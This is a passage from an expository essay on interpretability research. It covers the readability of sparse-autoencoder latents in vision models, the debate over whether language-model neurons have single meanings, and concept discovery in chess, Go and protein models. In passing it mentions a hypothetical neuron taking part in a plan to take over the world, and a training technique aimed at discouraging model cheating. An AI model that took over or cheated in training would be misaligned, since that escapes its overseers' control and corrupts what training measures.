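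*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found a flaw in this test. People could often pick the right image by elimination, without understanding the feature. The team replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the feature, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the model ViT-B/32. In the original study, people had scored 83% and 80% on these models. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

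Colin's team designed a test and ran it on six vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they learned from images people had sorted into classes. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

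The team trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of each model, with 38 latents active at a time. The SAE for ViT-S had 3,840 latents and the others had 7,680. The team then took one photo from each of 559 broad categories and picked the three latents that contributed most to the model's classification of it. They left out latents that were active on more than a tenth of all patches.

In each trial, a participant saw nine photos that strongly activated a latent, heatmaps of where it responded in each, and a synthetic image made to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked where they thought the latent would respond in a new photo, while others described the latent in their own words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

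The click score depends on how the chosen spot ranks among all the pixels in the photo. If *p* is the share of pixels with a lower activation, and *m* is the same share for a pixel of exactly average activation, then:

score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose an average pixel outranks 70% of the photo. A click on a spot that outranks 94% scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3, or 0.9. A click on a spot that outranks 35% scores 0.25.

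The team scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the parts of the images that activate the latent, and unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same latent are. The table gives click scores out of 100 and participants' confidence in their descriptions out of 5.

| Model | Learned from | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
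|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to read than ViT-B, although they classify images more accurately. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on clicks and agreement, so a researcher's feeling of having understood a latent is a poor guide to whether they have understood it.

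Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and readability are unrelated, but six models are too few to show this. By the team's own significance test, a correlation across six models has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and skill at outlining objects was −0.77, and all six correlations with classification and outlining were negative. On a third task, grouping patches that belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a substantial decline in readability as capability rises.

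The two supervised models differ mainly in size, so comparing them avoids some of this uncertainty. The larger one scored higher on clicks and agreement and about the same on plausibility. This result fits the rising part of Olah's curve, but it comes from only one pair of models.

The foundation models differ from the supervised ones in more than strength. A supervised model learns to sort images into categories that people chose, so it isn't surprising that people recognise its features. The foundation models also learned from broader data and may have more features, but their SAEs had no more latents than ViT-B's. Some of those latents may therefore blend features that a larger dictionary would separate.

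Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of readability was locality: latents that responded to a small area of an image were easier to read than latents that responded to large parts of it. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. They suggest that foundation models may owe part of their performance to "superhuman" features that people cannot easily make sense of, but the correlations support a simpler explanation, that some latents are hard to read because they respond to too much of the image. A latent that responds to a whole street scene is hard to point at, even though people understand street scenes. DINOv3, one of the most capable models in the set, was trained explicitly to encourage local features, and it scored almost nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2.

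### Language-model neurons in 2023

Early results for language models looked worse. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, using a method that researchers later applied to SAEs. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons had a good label. The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

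*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model. A rater scored the interpretability of its neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The team then trained an SAE on the model and found many features that people could interpret. Results like these persuaded much of the field that superposition made neurons the wrong thing to study.

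### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He had started the 2023 labelling project at OpenAI and, with Olah, had found the circuit that the field took as its standard example of superposition.

His best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks put unrelated things together. According to a LessWrong explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, they had ruled out a shared concept such as sleekness because the neuron responded only to cats and cars, and not to other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets.

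Cammarata looked at the same images again and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to cats and cars after the fact, because the V-shape description also lets us predict which other images should and shouldn't activate the neuron. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

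He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that developers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version, which had the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model has several.

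These experiments undermine the evidence for Olah's curve more than the 2023 results did. Olah saw readability improve from weaker image models to InceptionV1, but the models also had different architectures. If a change of architecture can make a layer readable without making the network larger, part of that improvement may have come from architecture rather than strength. The small models also didn't show the confusing stretch in the middle of the curve. Olah had expected weak models to use muddled approximations, whereas Cammarata describes their concepts as clear but broad.

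For language models, Cammarata's main estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with about 32 billion weights. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job on each pole.

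### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains neurons that still seem to do several things by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things that build on what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected both "iy" and "do it yourself" by chance.

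Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, as with tulips and tax law. Many other pairings would work about as well, so researchers who knew that a neuron responds to tulips could infer almost nothing about what else it responds to. They would need something like an SAE before they could study the features. If neurons instead combine related things, researchers can start with the neurons and look for the relation.

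The relation between the inputs that activate a neuron isn't always visible. In one language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too. A reader who knew neither the encoding nor the language would have called this simple concept an arbitrary mixture.

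Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found another reason why neurons can seem to mix unrelated concepts more than they do. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to passages about a password-cracking tool and to passages about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool's name is John the Ripper. The usual automated label describes the inputs and doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another.

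None of this shows that superposition is absent from language models. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features as the arrows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the arrows are perpendicular.

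If each neuron in a model had exactly one job, researchers could study neurons directly as an alternative to SAEs. They would still have a reason to use SAEs on the running list of numbers that neurons add their results to and later layers read. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons add to a list of only 1,600 numbers, so the directions they write to couldn't all be perpendicular. Many of the SAEs in published studies work on this kind of list.

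### How much of the improvement is in the models?

The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 measure different things, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned, so the increase doesn't prove that stronger models are easier to read. The 2023 measure required a short label to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to each token, whereas the 2026 estimate is a judgement about whether a pole has one main function.

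Cammarata's new look at GPT-2 XL lets us roughly separate the effect of changed methods from the effect of better models. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four points. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2019, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard. The difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B accounts for at most another 20 points, and even that figure comes from comparing neurons in GPT-2 XL with poles in Qwen3-32B.

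Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought it defined single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still looked to him like mixtures of meanings. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on which weak activations are ignored and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and the percentage as a rough indication.

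Anyone who looks hard enough can also find something in common between almost any two things. A fair test would check whether descriptions predict how neurons respond to new text, and whether random directions get equally good descriptions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that followed the essay, includes both kinds of test and concludes that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

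*DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting neurons into more specific parts, shows three harder-to-describe neurons from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third had an automated label score of 0.93, so a neuron can score highly even if it responds to more than one kind of text. Three examples from a tiny model are weak evidence about the average neuron in a large one, and Cammarata expects larger models to do better.

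### Narrower neurons, and more of them

Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. One neuron he describes responds to the feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase outperforms a more expensive rival. English has no single word for this feeling, but people understand it at once. If models improve mostly by adding concepts like this one, labels will get longer, but people will still be able to understand them.

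Others at Goodfire expect the same. In Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Thomas Fel says that larger models should have cleaner representations of concepts. His team's technique uses signals from inside a model to discourage cheating during training, but the team had tested it only on models about 1/300 the size of the strongest ones.

Narrower neurons can make a model as a whole harder to follow. A red sports car activates one neuron in a network with a single "car" neuron, but three in a network with separate neurons for colour, body shape and price range. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. The researchers recorded the fewest neurons a model could keep without its loss rising by more than 2.9%, a limit they took from Tigges and colleagues.

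Tests of 23 openly available models included four families of ordinary (dense) models. In all four, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many as the smallest does.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
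|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is the clearest published trend with model size for neurons, although it measures how much there is to read rather than how easy it is to read. When the researchers posted it on LessWrong, they had not yet published their own test of the 90% claim.

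Inneratom-ai also questioned how sparse neurons are in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Tigges's team found that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by only 2.9%. But they left untouched another expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons brings the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the limit on added loss.

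The large number of neurons makes another of Nanda's objections more serious. He worries that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they can't guarantee a complete picture. As Hindustan Times paraphrases his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, they form about 41 billion pairs, and labels for single neurons don't describe what the pairs do.

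If 2–4% of those 286,000 neurons were not understood, roughly 5,700 to 11,400 would be unexplained on every token. Most of them may be harmless. But if a model used concepts beyond human understanding, those concepts would be in this remainder, and an estimate of 90% or even 97% gives no information about them.

It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the strongest models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

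### Do stronger models resemble people less?

People should find a model's features easier to read if the model sorts the world roughly as they do. Colin and colleagues tested this by comparing their six image models with human judgements of similarity. The most readable latents tended to be in the models that best matched people's broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. The correlation was about 0.85 on one set of human judgements but weaker, and not statistically significant, on another. Readability did not measurably depend on whether a model matched human judgements of fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, or on whether it relied on the same parts of an image as people do.

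If models came to resemble people less as they got stronger, readability might therefore suffer. There is some evidence that they do. Oh and Schuler (2023) asked, in the title of a paper, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* People read more slowly when a word is unexpected, and a language model gives a measure of how unexpected it is:

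surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Across several families of models, the larger models predicted text better, but their surprisal values predicted human reading times worse. They especially underestimated how long people spend on names. Suppose an article mentions a minor composer by first name. A large model may have seen the full name often enough to give the surname a probability of 1/2, while most readers can't predict it and slow down.

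So the larger models differed from readers because they remembered more. Nothing suggests that they had a concept of composers that people lack. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) showed that the result also depends on which layer the predictions come from. When predictions came from internal layers instead of the last one, larger models matched human reading at least as well as smaller ones.

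Language models have been beyond human level at predicting text for years. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this than even a small version of GPT-3. If readability fell as soon as a model outperformed people at its training task, the fall should have begun before anybody trained SAEs on language models. Researchers have since found readable latents and neurons in language models, which is evidence against a sudden collapse when models pass human level, though predicting human-written text may reward human concepts more than other tasks do.

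Vision research has also found that models can become less like the brain as they perform better. *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving Into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (Linsley, Fel and colleagues, 2023) compared image models with recordings from a part of monkeys' brains that helps them recognise objects. For years, more accurate models had predicted these recordings better, but among newer models, the more accurate ones predicted them worse. The models relied on different parts of the image than the brain did, and this mismatch grew with accuracy. Extra training that rewarded models for using the parts people use reduced the mismatch.

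Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 models under controlled conditions for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, and their result was less worrying. As models grew, their match to brain recordings levelled off rather than falling, and their match to behaviour kept improving. The decline among published models may therefore come from how developers trained them rather than from their strength. That decline is also only indirectly relevant to labels, since in the experiment by Colin's team, looking where people look didn't make a model's latents more readable.

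### Models that agree with each other

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their proposal is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but they support it with measurements.

The team compared models by giving them the same items and checking which items each model represented as similar. Suppose an image model places a photo of a lighthouse closest to photos of cliffs, boats and harbours. If a language model places the lighthouse photo's caption closest to the captions of those same photos, the two models agree. Strong image models agreed with each other more than weak ones did, and better language models agreed more with image models. Weak models differed from one another in many ways, which fits the idea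 that they use improvised substitutes for the concepts they lack.

Agreement between language and image models was still low. The best score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the two kinds of model shared roughly one in six of an item's closest neighbours. Huh's team left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but the agreement about close neighbours remained.

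Even if models converged completely, the concepts they shared might not be human ones. The blood-test pattern described earlier, which separates high-risk from low-risk patients with the same diagnosis, is an example. Two companies could independently train models on data from such patients, and both models might learn the pattern because it improves their predictions. The models would then share a concept that no doctor has. If people have missed part of how the world works, models that converge on an accurate picture of it will differ from people on that part.

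Models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with reality. Most use similar architectures and learn from much the same web pages, so they may share errors and shortcuts.

Convergence would still make labelling easier. If every strong medical model contained the same blood-test feature, doctors would have to learn it only once, and researchers could look for it in each new model by checking which latent responds to the same patients.

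## What has been found inside systems that already outperform people?

Board games and biology are the closest available test of interpretability beyond human level, because some systems in these fields already do things no person can. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system for chess, Go and shogi, is especially useful because it learned only by playing against itself, with no human examples to copy.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The search program uses the network to try out many continuations. Together they play better than any person, but most researchers study only the network, so their results don't cover the search.

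### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for factors such as king safety and mobility. The team added 116 of its own, such as forks and pins. Using positions from human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

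For concepts with a numerical value, the team scored the probes on new positions using the formula for explained variance, where 1 is perfect. One of the more complex concepts was Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its formulas. Early in training, the probes could hardly predict it. By step 64,000 of a million, they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, when the network's opening moves were also changing quickly. A few never became readable, and concepts about pawns were especially likely to score badly.

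The network's piece values also came to resemble those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it understood what the pieces were worth. This matched the measurements, which showed piece values becoming important to the network's evaluation in the same period.

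Some of the disagreements between AlphaZero and Stockfish were easy to explain. The team looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formulas don't need to account for the pending capture, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through, so its network has to recognise that the queen is about to fall. A researcher who saw only the low probe accuracy might have suspected that AlphaZero judges positions in an alien way.

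As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can't show that the network uses a concept. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the concept. Probes also find only what researchers look for, so even a perfect score on every human concept wouldn't show how much else the network contains.

### What the later layers leave unexplained

Several human concepts became harder to find in the later layers. Probes predicted threats and the difference in material most accurately at an early layer, and their accuracy dropped sharply after that. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the same pattern in a newer network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Guessing would give about 50%.

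This drop resembles the fall at the end of Olah's curve but has a simpler explanation. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used the threats to choose one, it no longer needs information about them. McGrath and colleagues suggest this, and also that later layers may store the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read. In either case, the network would not have replaced human concepts with better ones.

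The team also used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for concepts they hadn't chosen. Like an SAE, it rebuilds activations from a set of parts without labels. Some parts made sense. One showed which squares the opponent's pieces could reach along diagonals, and another counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But the team could not explain most parts from the later layers.

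The analysis split each layer's activity into only 36 parts, although the network has 256 numbers for each square of the board. If the network stores more features than it has dimensions, 36 parts must mix many of them, and a mixture of ordinary chess concepts can be as hard to interpret as a concept humans don't have. The unexplained parts are therefore better evidence of the method's limits than of what AlphaZero's concepts are like.

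### Extracting concepts that people may lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, then tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

The team looked for a direction in AlphaZero's activations using convex optimisation rather than an SAE. AlphaZero's search produces a best line of play and several worse ones from the same position. The researchers ran the network on the positions along these lines and required the better line to score higher in the chosen direction than the worse one at every step. Many directions can meet this condition, so they used the optimisation to pick one with few nonzero entries.

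Suppose the activations have three entries, and they are (2, 5, 1) for the better line of play and (2, 1, 1) for the worse one. The direction (0, 1, 0) separates the two, and whatever the second entry represents is stronger in the better line. This direction is much like a probe, except that AlphaZero supplies the examples, so nobody has to know the concept beforehand.

Most directions found this way are probably of little use to anyone, so the team filtered them. The teachability filter checked whether another network could learn the concept. The team collected positions that scored highly in the concept's direction and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually played different moves in them from the final version. It trained the student to match the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the others. The team dropped concepts that did not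 improve the student enough, which removed 97.6% of them.

The novelty filter tested whether each remaining concept was better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. For each set of games, the team found the main directions in which the network's activations vary, then tried to rebuild the concept from those directions. Suppose a concept is the vector (0.6, 0.8), and activations vary only along the first axis in human games but along both axes in AlphaZero's. The human directions can rebuild only the 0.6, leaving a squared error of 0.64, while AlphaZero's can rebuild the whole vector. The team kept the concepts it could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 initial concepts passed both filters.

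A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to every chess player. The filter measures the network's activations on human games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in those games.

### Testing the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They first attempted puzzles based on the concepts, without help. They then studied those puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions and calculated lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

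| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with rounds of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved only one more puzzle after studying, and the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If study had no effect and every answer were independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about one in 40 experiments. That is reasonable evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show what the players learned.

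The main text describes no control group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style. Someone who has just seen it reject the natural move ten times will be more willing to choose an odd one, even without understanding any particular concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate learning a concept from picking up the style. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls the human study preliminary and presents it as a proof of concept.

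I still find the result encouraging. The best players in the world initially missed three-quarters of the moves, so the concepts were not obvious to them. They improved after a short period of study, as one would expect if the concepts were learnable with effort. But even then they missed more than half of the new puzzles, and the experiment doesn't show whether more study would have closed the gap.

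The result also applies only to the concepts that survived the filters. Many of the other 97.6% may have been accidents of the search for directions rather than concepts AlphaZero used, so their removal doesn't show that they were beyond human understanding. But any concept too complicated for the student network would also have been removed, and we can't infer from the share that survived how many of each kind there were.

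### Looking ahead

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project built on the same ideas as AlphaZero, so researchers can often study its internals more easily than AlphaZero's. Its newer networks are transformers that treat the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats the tokens of a text. Some play at grandmaster level even without search.

A network without search might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might work through a sequence of moves internally, as a person does. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that a chess network does the second. They used tactical puzzles with one best line, chosen so that the answer was hard to find without considering later moves.

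Suppose White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White's queen then delivers mate on another square. If the network looks ahead, it should represent that other square as important before the knight has moved. To test this, researchers replaced the activations on single squares with activations from a slightly altered position and measured how much the output changed. The change was unusually large for the target square of the move two turns ahead. They also found parts of the network that move information between the squares of later moves and earlier ones, and a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

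So in these positions, part of a very strong player's skill is something any beginner would recognise: "I go there, they go there, then I go there." But the choice of puzzles made this result more likely, and the network may rely on quite different processes in quiet positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that look-ahead varied a great deal between positions. In some, the network used information about moves up to seven ahead, and it considered several possible lines.

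Even a perfect understanding of the network's look-ahead isn't enough to predict its moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the right move in a middle layer but outputs a different one. It concludes that look-ahead still operates in these puzzles, but habits the network learned in training override it.

### Sparse methods on chess networks

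The studies so far used probes, matrix factorisation and directions drawn from search. Researchers have also trained SAEs on game-playing networks, though mostly to recover things people already know. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on chess and Othello models and checked whether the latents matched facts about the board, such as which piece stands on a square. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses a similar test with 93 labelled chess concepts, but the network it studies, Maia-2, imitates human players of different strengths. Tests like these check only whether an SAE finds known concepts, so finding a new one would not raise its score.

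*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of SAE-like methods on a very strong network. It breaks up the computation of Leela's BT4 network using two relatives of the SAE. One, the transcoder, takes the input of a network component and reconstructs its output from a few active latents. The other does something similar for attention, the part of the transformer that moves information between squares.

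Three chess players rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, transcoder latents scored 4.15 for how consistent their activations were, attention latents 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. This chess network's neurons don't seem to be mostly clean, even if neurons in language models are, as Cammarata argues.

The three raters' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, ranged from just over 1000 to above 2100. The best grandmasters are rated around 2800. So people far weaker than the network could see regularities in its latents. But someone can notice that a latent always fires on squares next to the king without knowing how the network uses that latent.

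Chess allows a stricter test because a computer can check many labels automatically. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for selected latents and compared each rule with its latent's activations. They measured how often the rule held on squares where the latent fired, and how often the latent fired on squares where the rule held.

| Label | Firings that fit | Fitting squares where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
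| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where one's own queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The simple labels were almost perfect, while the tactical ones were much less reliable. The latent for mate threats fired on only a tenth of the squares where its rule applied, so someone using the label to predict when it fires would raise nine false alarms for every correct prediction. The label is probably too broad, as in the "don't stop" problem, and the latent responds only to a particular kind of mate threat. Lin and colleagues explain the low figures in the last column this way. Nobody has yet found a simple description of that narrower kind, and there may not be one.

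They also traced one decision in detail, in a position where White could checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network on its own gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Any club player would find the mate, so a network that plays at grandmaster level can still fall below human level in a single position.

The mate works because a white bishop guards the square where the queen lands and no black piece defends it. Lin and colleagues found attention latents that carried the bishop's control to that square. Blocking this information lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the latents strongly in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%, but a push that strong may also disturb other things. Activating a latent that marks squares defended by the opponent's rook, as if a black rook defended the pawn, lowered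 the probability to 9.3%.

The most interesting test explained the network's hesitation. When the team switched off the latent for the pawn in front of White's king, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% they got by removing the pawn from the board. The network had apparently given too much weight to White's defence. This is a good example of sparse methods working on a strong network, because they found the relevant latents, people could understand them, and interventions had the expected effect. However, the researchers chose this case, and the network was unusually weak in it.

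In a harder position, the network correctly found a sacrifice. The latents reflected several considerations a grandmaster might have, but the team found none for how the knights worked together, which was part of why the sacrifice was good. Some other latents were also hard to interpret, and Lin and colleagues can't say whether this is because of reconstruction errors, features with several dimensions, the network itself or their own limited understanding of chess. Language models struggled to label latents reliably, even when given the exact board and the squares where a latent fired.

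An older method gave a more worrying result in Go. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) studies KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top players. The method explains the network's evaluation as a sum of contributions from groups of stones, where a group counts only if all its stones are present. Ten stones can form 1,024 groups, including the empty one. Only a small number of these mattered, but most of those contained many stones. An explanation can therefore be sparse and still hard to read, because each part is complicated. A contribution that depends on nine stones at once can be described exactly, but nobody could learn much from it without finding a simpler pattern behind it.

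### Proteins and genomes

Even experts can't tell a protein's function at a glance from its amino acid sequence. Protein language models learn by filling in missing amino acids in millions of these sequences, so their latents may represent patterns that people have never noticed.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein model from Meta. In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 latents, about a quarter, matched known biological annotations such as binding sites and structural motifs. The latents in a layer covered up to 143 known concepts, while the model's neurons covered at most 15. SAEs trained on a version of the model with random weights still found latents for single amino acids but none for the more complex concepts. This is reassuring, given that randomizing a language model's weights often hardly changed label scores.

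The other three-quarters may still be understandable to people. A latent may lack a match because it blends several features, responds to something trivial that no database records, or responds to a pattern biologists haven't yet described. Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions of latents and tested whether the descriptions predicted the latents' activations on other proteins. This worked for some of the latents without a match.

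The clearest successes filled gaps in existing knowledge. One latent responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box, and it also fired on a protein whose database entry didn't mention one. A second database confirmed that the pattern was there. The SAE had found an omission in the first database, but biologists already knew the concept.

Bonnie Berger's group at MIT reached similar conclusions about ESM-2 in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025). Many latents corresponded to protein families or to terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. The group also used a language model to label the latents.

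The Arc Institute and the company Goodfire trained an SAE on Evo 2 (2025), a model that learned from the DNA of organisms across the tree of life. They found latents for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for structures in the proteins that the genes produce. Another latent responded both to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It therefore seems to represent something about viruses rather than one kind of location in the genome. Here, too, the researchers recognised the latents by comparing them with what biologists already knew.

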